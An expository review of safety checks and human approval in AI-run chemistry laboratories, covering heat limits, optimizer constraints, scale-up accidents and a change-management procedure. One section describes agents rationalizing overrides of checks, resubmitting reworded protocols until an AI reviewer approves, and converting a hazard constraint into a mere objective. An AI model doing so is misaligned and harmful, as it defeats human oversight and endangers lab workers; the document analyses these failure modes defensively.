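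0.2 × 100,000 / 300 ≈ 67 watts

This is 12 times the heat output that the chemist had in mind. With five variables, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, and few reviewers will work through them all. It is better to approve a limit on the combined quantity, such as

n × q / t ≤ P

where n is the amount of reagent, q is the heat per mole, t is the addition time and P is the heat that the cooling can safely remove. If P is 30 watts, adding 0.2 moles must take at least 11 minutes. If the reagent can build up in the flask instead of reacting at once, the limits should also cap the unreacted amount.

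*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents that work with molecules, gives a sensible basis for choosing among the three kinds of approval. It argues that an agent's risk depends on its authority, whether its actions are reversible, which substances and equipment it can affect, and the consequences of an error. Measuring samples people have already prepared can go ahead under campaign limits. Adding acid to a flask of leftover bleach is irreversible and could hurt someone, so a chemist should approve that protocol individually, at least until the laboratory has run it several times.

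### Reviewers who approve by habit

If 98 of every 100 protocols are safe, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time and will appear reliable until an unsafe protocol causes an accident. Doctors in the hospital studies overrode most drug-interaction alerts, and chemists who see many false alarms may well do the same.

A laboratory can test for this by occasionally submitting a protocol with a known hazard, such as the bleach oxidation without bisulfite, and counting how many reviewers stop it. The software must prevent the robot from running the test protocol even if a reviewer approves it. The laboratory can also check approval times, since four seconds is too short to review a 50-step synthesis properly.

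A compiled protocol may contain hundreds of pump and valve commands, and a reviewer who can't follow them has little choice but to trust the author. A useful summary would list which chemicals come into contact, in what amounts and at what temperature, along with everything that changed since the last approval. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes something similar for finished runs on VERID, where reviewers see each line of code next to video of the robot and the changing contents of each well. The same kind of view, made from a simulated run, would help a chemist decide whether to approve a protocol.

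Even a good summary won't help an approver who doesn't know the chemistry. Software could route protocols by hazard, so that only chemists who have worked with metal hydrides can approve a protocol that uses sodium hydride. If no such chemist is available, the protocol should wait.

### Where an AI reviewer fits

A language model could make up for some of the weaknesses of human reviewers, such as boredom after the hundredth protocol. The most relevant example is El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest using it before a researcher approves a campaign's limits, which is a good idea because the researcher still makes the decision and has time to act on the advice.

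The suggestion is little evidence of how well the agent works. Liu and colleagues have not connected the two systems, and they report no figures for how many hazards El Agente Seguro finds or how many safe experiments it flags. The two papers also share six authors, so the suggestion isn't an independent endorsement. Before relying on such an agent, a laboratory would need those two figures for protocols like its own, and would need to know whether the agent considers amounts, heating and the contents of shared waste bottles.

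*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested general-purpose models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concluded that they were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. It also warns that researchers may trust unsafe answers because a model appears to understand the subject. Models have improved quickly, and the newest would probably score higher, but a good score on written questions would not guarantee that a model will detect a missing bisulfite step in a long protocol.

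A laboratory can use an AI reviewer's verdict to inform a person, to block a run or to clear one. To compare these uses with invented figures, suppose that 20 of 1,000 protocols are hazardous, and that the AI reviewer flags 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It then raises 18 true flags and 49 false ones. Suppose also that chemists catch half of the hazards when they read all 1,000 protocols unaided, but 90% of the hazards in protocols the AI reviewer has flagged.

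| How the laboratory uses the AI reviewer | Protocols that chemists read | Hazardous protocols that run |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | 10 |
| It flags protocols, and chemists read all of them | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| It flags protocols and clears the rest | 67 | 3.8 |

Automatically clearing unflagged protocols looks surprisingly good here because it avoids 933 reviews for every 1,000 protocols and lets through only one more hazardous protocol than having chemists read them all. If the chemists stopped reading unflagged protocols carefully, both policies would let through the same number of hazards, and the laboratory would in practice have automatic clearance with a person's name on every approval.

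The comparison depends on how serious the hazards missed by the AI reviewer are. Letting the AI clear runs without a chemist is probably worth it if those hazards are minor spills, but if one could be an explosion, the extra chance of catching it justifies a lot of a chemist's reading time. The figures are also based on the assumption that chemists catch half of what the AI misses. They may catch less, because both may miss the same unusual reactions.

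A reasonable policy is to let the AI reviewer block any protocol until a qualified person looks at it, since a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary review. The AI reviewer should clear a protocol only when the worst likely outcome is minor and the laboratory has tested the reviewer on similar work. It should never override another check. If the reactive-group check rejects a protocol that the AI reviewer rates as safe, the AI's explanation can go into the override record, but a chemist should still decide.

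A check also needs a way to report uncertainty. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends automatically flagging any low-confidence safety prediction for review. This helps with new compounds, as long as the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. A model that confidently rates a hazardous protocol as safe would still let it through, so the laboratory should compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

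### Why an agent shouldn't approve its own override

An agent that wrote a protocol has already judged it good enough to submit. If it overlooked the reaction between acid and bisulfite then, it may easily do so again when it justifies an override. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this kind of mistake when it reviewed its own protocol in the PRISM tests.

If an agent is instructed to finish a campaign, overriding a check that blocks a run also helps it complete its task. It can produce a convincing reason why the rule doesn't apply this time without harmful intent. *Molecular LLM Agents* also points out that malicious inputs can get past a model's safety training and lead it to propose routes to hazardous compounds. An agent that can override checks would then be able to run those routes on the laboratory's equipment.

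Asking another copy of the same model to approve the override helps less than it may seem to, because both copies are likely to have the same gaps. Repeated requests weaken the check further. Suppose the reviewer misses a hazard 10% of the time and each verdict is independent. An agent that may submit the same dangerous protocol ten times will get it approved at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

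In practice, repeated verdicts on the same text wouldn't be fully independent, but an agent can also reword its explanation each time it resubmits a protocol. A refusal should therefore stay attached to the protocol until the agent changes the chemistry or a person lifts the refusal. Rewording the explanation shouldn't count as a change.

The agent can still do most of the paperwork, such as identifying the failed rule, attaching the exact protocol version, calculating how much bisulfite is needed and suggesting precautions. But approval should require a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent's account should have no permission to edit rules, limits or override records.

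This arrangement may leave a protocol waiting all night for a chemist. If a reaction is already under way, the agent should be able to start the laboratory's pre-approved cooling or quench without an override.

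## Whether checks run again when the plan changes

After each result, the optimizer in a self-driving laboratory changes the amounts, times or temperatures for the next run. By the end of a campaign, the robot may be running a protocol quite unlike the one that a chemist approved. A laboratory can handle this in three ways:

- A range check tests the whole range of permitted conditions once, before the campaign starts.
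- A proposal check tests each new set of conditions before the run that uses it.
- A command-time check tests each command just before a device receives it.

### The same reagents at four times the concentration

Suppose a reaction in acetonitrile releases 100 kJ for every mole of reagent, and a chemist approves it at 0.5 mol/L, starting at 25 °C. Warming a liter of the solution by 1 K (the same step as 1 °C) takes about 1.75 kJ. If no heat escapes, the mixture warms by

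0.5 × 100 / 1.75 ≈ 29 K

and reaches about 54 °C, well below acetonitrile's boiling point of 82 °C. The optimizer then finds that stronger solutions react faster and proposes 2 mol/L:

2 × 100 / 1.75 ≈ 114 K

That would heat the mixture to 139 °C, but the acetonitrile starts to boil when about half of the heat has yet to be released. The remaining heat could produce more than 80 liters of flammable vapor for every liter of solution. If most of that heat were released within a minute or two, an ordinary condenser might not return the vapor to the flask fast enough.

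Approval of the run at 0.5 mol/L therefore doesn't cover the run at 2 mol/L, even though the reagents are identical and a check based on reactive groups returns the same result for both. The amounts of reagent can also be identical, since dissolving 0.05 moles in 100 mL of acetonitrile gives 0.5 mol/L and dissolving the same 0.05 moles in 25 mL gives 2 mol/L. An optimizer allowed to vary the solvent volume could make this change without adjusting any reagent.

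Real flasks lose some heat, and slow addition spreads the heat out, so the calculation overestimates the temperature rise. It is still a sensible starting point when nobody has measured the cooling. It also shows that limits on concentration and temperature depend on each other. The mixture reaches its boiling point at about 1 mol/L when it starts at 25 °C, but at only 0.56 mol/L when it starts at 50 °C.

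### What each design misses

The table assumes that each check includes a suitable rule for the hazard. Even then, some changes get through.

| Change | Range check | Proposal check | Command-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted reagent | Misses it if the range lists a role, such as "base," instead of named chemicals | Catches it if the hazard data include the new reagent | Catches it, but perhaps with other reagents already in the flask |
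| Larger scale | Catches it only if the range caps the total amount | Catches it if the check accounts for cooling | Misses it if each addition is small and the software doesn't add them up |
| Higher concentration | Misses it if separate limits allow a dangerous combination | Catches it with a heat calculation | May catch it only at the last addition |
| Different order | Misses it if the range covers only amounts and conditions | Catches it | Catches an incompatible pair just before the two meet |
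| Higher temperature | Misses it if one limit applies to every solvent | Catches it if the limit depends on the solvent | Catches it if the software knows what is in the flask |
| Reused vessel | Misses any residue | Misses residue if the check assumes a clean vessel | Catches residue if the records are right |
| Step decided by a sensor | Misses it unless someone reviewed every possible outcome | Misses it for the same reason | Checks the step that the software actually chose |

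A range check takes the least work of the three, but the range may be much wider than the reviewer expects. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, Leonov, Hammer and colleagues (2024) added sensors and analytical instruments to the Chemputer and let an optimizer rewrite its XDL protocols between runs. In one campaign, the optimizer could set the volume of 30% hydrogen peroxide from 1 to 5 mL and the addition rate from 0.04 to 10 mL per minute, so the addition could take anywhere from six seconds to more than two hours. A reviewer who approves this range has to consider the worst case, which is probably 5 mL added in 30 seconds.

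Proposal checks handle combinations like that well because they test the exact values the robot will use, but they can miss hazards that several runs create together. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that with plates and parallel reactors, the optimizer selects a batch at a time. Suppose it proposes eight reactions that each give off 20 watts, and the reactors share a chiller that can remove 100 watts. Each reaction passes when checked alone, but together they produce 160 watts.

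Runs can also interact through the residue and waste they leave behind. In another of Leonov and colleagues' campaigns, the robot emptied the reactor after each run, rinsed it twice with solvent and reused it, so a check based on a clean flask would have relied on that rinse. Waste is harder to track. A campaign that varies the ratio of two reagents leaves an excess of one after some runs and of the other after the rest. If every run drains into the same bottle, the leftovers can react there without stirring or cooling.

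Command-time checks can use the recorded contents of the flask and the waste bottle, but they have little information about later steps. If the robot adds the reagent for the 2 mol/L reaction in 20 portions, each portion can warm the mixture by only about 6 K. All 20 would pass unless the software also calculated the total temperature rise.

A laboratory can use all three checks. The range check establishes the range a person has approved, the proposal check covers combinations within that range, and the command-time check covers the state of the equipment.

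### Steps decided by a sensor

Leonov and colleagues also let sensor readings change the protocol during a run. One of their reactions oxidizes a sulfur compound with hydrogen peroxide and gives off a lot of heat. The published procedure requires the mixture to stay below 75 °C. They wrote an XDL step that pauses the addition whenever the temperature rises above a threshold. They then ran the reaction on a 25-gram scale, ten times larger than before, and the mixture stayed below 75 °C throughout the addition.

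The robot then heated the mixture to 85 °C, as the published procedure specified, and the temperature probe recorded an uncontrolled release of heat. The rule for pausing applied only to the addition, which had already finished. Leonov and colleagues treat this as useful information for scaling up. It is useful, but it would have been safer to discover it on a batch smaller than 25 grams.

One possible cause is unreacted peroxide that built up during the addition. A rule that stops the pump only at high temperatures can't detect this buildup, because the mixture stays cool until it starts to react. For a reaction that should give off heat at once, the software should also stop the addition if the temperature doesn't rise as expected.

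When the team used a color sensor to detect the end of a reaction, fixed thresholds were unreliable because the light in the room changed. Tracking the rate of color change worked better. A protocol that waits for a sensor reading still needs a maximum waiting time and a safe action to take when that time runs out.

Before the run, a checker can consider every reading the sensor might give, much as BioScript's compiler considers every branch. If the temperature probe were stuck at 20 °C, the pump would add all the peroxide at full speed. If that could overheat the mixture, the laboratory should fit a second probe or a pump that can't run so fast.

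### What an optimizer's constraints do

Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimization. The optimizer fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of untested conditions and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then scores possible experiments by how useful they would be and proposes the one that scores best.

Most such optimizers allow any combination of permitted values. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a campaign with several solvents and a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C. That range suits water, but tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C, and an ordinary optimizer would apply the same range to both.

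Their solution, which they built into an optimizer called Gryffin, lets the user write a function c(x) that classifies any set of conditions x as feasible or infeasible. The optimizer then looks for

x* = arg min f(x), subject to c(x) = feasible

where f(x) is whatever the chemist wants to minimize, such as cost. Gryffin applies the constraint each time it chooses an experiment:

1. It draws random sets of conditions and discards the infeasible ones.
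2. It adjusts the remaining candidates to improve their scores.
3. If an adjustment would make a candidate infeasible, one version of Gryffin stops adjusting it, and another moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. It proposes the candidate with the best score.

This is a hard constraint, because the optimizer can never propose conditions outside it. A soft constraint only makes the optimizer less likely to propose some conditions, which is fine for a chemist's hunch about yields but not for a hazard.

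Gryffin and the other optimizers that Hickman and colleagues tested stayed within the constraints on all eight mathematical test problems, and Gryffin also stayed within limits on flow rates in a simulated synthesis. This way of enforcing constraints therefore seems reliable, at least in software, and the main risk is in what people write into the constraint function, c(x).

For the reaction in acetonitrile, a chemist could write

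T₀ + 100c / 1.75 ≤ 72

where T₀ is the starting temperature in °C and c is the concentration in mol/L. This keeps the mixture 10 degrees below its boiling point even if no heat escapes. It allows up to 0.82 mol/L from 25 °C and up to 0.39 mol/L from 50 °C.

The margin matters because an optimizer will find the best permitted conditions, which often lie right at the limit. Suppose the reaction actually releases 120 kJ per mole instead of 100. At 0.82 mol/L, the mixture would reach about 81 °C and just avoid boiling. Without the margin, the optimizer could have chosen 1 mol/L, and the mixture would have boiled.

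The constraint protects only against the hazard that the chemist encoded. If the product starts to decompose at 65 °C, the optimizer may still propose 0.8 mol/L, which could heat the mixture to 71 °C. If the reaction gives off gas in a closed vessel, the constraint doesn't limit the pressure. The optimizer doesn't account for any other hazard, so if hotter mixtures give better yields, it will search for the hottest one that the constraint allows.

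### Learning limits from failures

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* contrasts two optimizers that try to find the limits of safe or feasible conditions during a campaign. SafeOpt explores outward from conditions already known to be safe, but it depends on an adequate model of the constraint. Anubis learns from failed experiments which conditions are feasible. Learning from failure is reasonable when a failure means a ruined sample, but not when it could mean an explosion.

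The software also has to record failures correctly. In one campaign in *La Agente Óptima*, an AI agent searched for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent that would give droplets a particular shape on a surface. Its program recorded every failed test as a very bad result. After it recorded one impossible mixture this way, the next eight proposals all contained less than 20% ethanol, although the best result came from a mixture with about 50%. The program also recorded two later failures as bad results, though a misplaced light had caused them.

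The agent recognized the mistake and proposed a new rule, which was to try a failed measurement up to twice more and then treat the result as missing. That is a good rule for a blurred image of a droplet, but if the software had stopped a reaction because it was overheating, the robot could repeat the hazard twice. The software should record a safety stop as a separate kind of result and not propose similar reactions until a person has reviewed the stop.

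### When the range or the goal changes

A range check is valid only until the range changes, and researchers often widen the range when a campaign goes well. Leonov and colleagues ran 37 reactions in one campaign and raised the yield from 27% to 49%. They then lowered the minimum temperature from 25 °C to 0 °C, allowed more of one reagent and ran 13 more reactions, which brought the yield to 77%.

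The optimizer moved to temperatures below the freezing point of the solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, which is around 19 °C. Freezing can be dangerous if it stops the stirrer. A constraint against freezing would have prevented this, but it might have ruled out the conditions that gave the highest yield. A chemist should weigh the danger against the possible loss of yield when the range changes, before the optimizer finds the new conditions.

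AI agents can now change the range themselves. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Sara that supervises a Bayesian optimizer. During a run, Sara can change the search region, the objectives and the constraints, and can turn a constraint into an objective. In benchmark tests, this flexibility helped when requirements changed partway through.

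An agent could effectively remove a safety limit by turning it from a constraint into an objective. If "stay below 72 °C" becomes "prefer lower temperatures," the agent can choose any temperature whenever the yield is high enough. This is one more reason not to let an agent edit hazard limits. The agent can still narrow its search, because every experiment in the narrower range was also in the approved one.

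A new goal can also move the search within an unchanged range. In another campaign in *La Agente Óptima*, the agent first optimized both the yield of a light-driven reaction and a "green score" that penalized heavy use of reagents, catalyst and light. When the operator asked for yield alone, the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8% and the green score fell from 82.5 to 74.4. A reviewer who had considered the whole range would not need to check again, but a review based only on typical runs would no longer cover what the robot was doing.

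The platform in that campaign checked each request against the equipment's current capabilities, and a technician had to certify the vial positions before any chemistry began. These checks can catch an impossible setting or a misplaced vial, but a change of goal affects neither check.

### The Toronto campaign

In a campaign by Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto, a researcher approved limits once and software checked every request against them. An AI agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls, to find the best way to make a dye. People then pipetted the 28 mixtures by hand, let them react for 16 hours and quenched them with thiosulfate. After that, the agent decided only which of the finished samples to measure and in what order.

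Each request went through four layers of checks:

1. The agent's own process checked the request's format, the emergency stop, the agent's permission, the approved limits and the method.
2. The database service confirmed that the agent had access to the project and that the sample existed, then created a record of the measurement.
3. A service on the computer beside the instrument reserved the instrument and checked its state, the queue and the list of approved methods.
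4. After submission, the software checked the instrument's status to find any run that had failed to start.

The table sorts the 12 requests that the software refused or deferred, out of 465 tool calls.

| Reason | Requests | Where the software stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher hadn't switched on the agent's permission | 1 | Agent's process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's process |
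| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent's process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Service beside the instrument |
| The queue was full | 1 | Service beside the instrument |

The agent responded sensibly to refusals. When it lacked permission, for example, it posted its request for the researcher to review. Many of the 465 tool calls presumably only read or analyzed data, so 12 in 465 is not the refusal rate for physical actions. The agent submitted only 31 injections, 11 of them before the campaign was approved.

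The interface couldn't amend an approved campaign, so someone raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 directly in the record. The checks kept running but compared each request with the new limit. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it would have fit within the original limit.

The software could guard against such edits by storing a fingerprint of the approved limits and blocking the run if the record no longer matches it. The interface also needs a quick way to approve amendments, or researchers with good reasons to change the limits will keep editing the record.

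Raising a limit may also change how an agent searches. Liu and colleagues later replayed the campaign with stored data and different injection limits. Under tight limits, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. When it could measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection. This is weak evidence because they ran the 28-injection version only once. Still, approving a larger limit may also mean approving a different series of experiments.

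All of these checks were operational rather than chemical. This would matter much more if the agent also chose which mixtures to prepare. Each well received 100 micromoles of thiosulfate to destroy at most 8 micromoles of oxidant. If the agent raised the oxidant tenfold and left the thiosulfate unchanged, some oxidant might survive, and none of the published checks tests for that. El Agente Seguro could help by assessing hazards before approval, but it would have to repeat the assessment after every amendment.

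### Scale-up at Texas Tech

People were changing experiments without a new review long before AI agents existed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes an accident on January 7, 2010, in which a graduate student lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

He and a first-year student had been making an explosive compound, a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more for their tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams but had only told some students about it in person. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. No written rule required the two students to consult anyone before scaling up, and they didn't.

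They had found that small amounts of the compound didn't explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and assumed larger amounts wouldn't either. The student was stirring part of the batch in hexane when it detonated. An optimizer can make the same mistake, because a model fitted to results from 300 milligrams contains no evidence about 10 grams.

Sigmann's *Communicating Safety Information* describes the change as a roughly hundredfold scale-up made without assessing the safety consequences. Software could have caught it with a single hard limit on the amount of product. The same limit would have caught an earlier mistake in the same research groups, when a student used the wrong units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor discovered that mistake only by asking about the amount at a group meeting. After the 2010 accident, the professors set a written limit of 50 milligrams.

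Scale also matters for reactions that merely get warm. A flask of the same shape that holds 1,000 times as much has only 100 times the surface, so each liter has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat. The calculation for acetonitrile gives the same temperature rise at any scale because it assumes that no heat escapes. At 10 mL that assumption usually makes the estimate far too high, but at 10 L it may be nearly correct.

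The Chemical Safety Board found no guidelines on how research laboratories should manage such changes. It pointed to the US Department of Energy's manual for explosives, which requires anyone who wants an exemption from a safety requirement to ask in writing. An experienced engineer reviews the request, and an approved request must include a plan for any new risks.

### A procedure for changed protocols

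The following procedure combines the checks that automated laboratories already use with the way industry manages changes. No published source describes the procedure as a whole.

1. **Approve one version.** Record a fingerprint of the compiled protocol, together with the approved limits, the hazard rules, the equipment map, the concentrations in the bottles and the assumptions behind the approval, such as 100 kJ per mole.
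2. **Find every change.** Compare each new version with the last one that a person approved. Include changes made by compilers, repair loops and agents, and changes in the laboratory such as a new bottle.
3. **Trace the effects.** Follow each change through every later step that uses the same material or vessel, including the quench and the waste. More oxidant, for example, may need more thiosulfate.
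4. **Check again.** Run quick checks on the whole protocol. Repeat slow ones, such as detailed simulations or laboratory measurements, only where the change could affect the result.
5. **Keep or void the approval.** If the new version passes every check and stays within the approved limits, run it. Otherwise, void the approval for that version and hold it for a person.
6. **Check each command.** Before a device acts, confirm that the command belongs to an approved version and that the laboratory is in a suitable state.
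7. **Compare the result with the assumptions.** If the mixture warmed more than predicted, void the approval of every version that relied on the same figure.

Parts of this already exist in software. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory that tests each action before and after running it, and ties each record to a specific version of the simulation so that anyone can replay it exactly. A failed action leaves the simulated chemicals unchanged, but real chemicals stay mixed, so a physical laboratory has to finish steps 1 to 5 before the run starts.

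The next table applies the procedure to the reaction in acetonitrile. The chemist has approved acetonitrile as the only solvent, a volume of up to 200 mL, and the 72 °C upper limit on the calculated temperature.

| Proposed run | Calculated highest temperature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mol/L from 25 °C, 100 mL | 59 °C | Run under the existing approval |
| 0.5 mol/L from 45 °C, 100 mL | 74 °C | Void: too hot |
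| 2 mol/L from 25 °C, 25 mL | 139 °C, if the solvent didn't boil first | Void: too hot |
| 0.5 mol/L from 25 °C, 2 L | 54 °C | Void: volume above the limit |
| 0.5 mol/L from 25 °C, 100 mL of acetone | About 55 °C | Void: solvent not approved |

The run in acetone shows why the list of solvents matters. Its calculated temperature is far below 72 °C, but acetone boils at 56 °C, so the constraint written for acetonitrile would allow a mixture close to boiling.

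If the software voids an approval during a run, it should continue to the next safe waiting point or start the approved quench.

If most proposals fall outside the approved limits, it is better to review a wider range once, with its worst combinations worked out in advance, than to approve each proposal separately.
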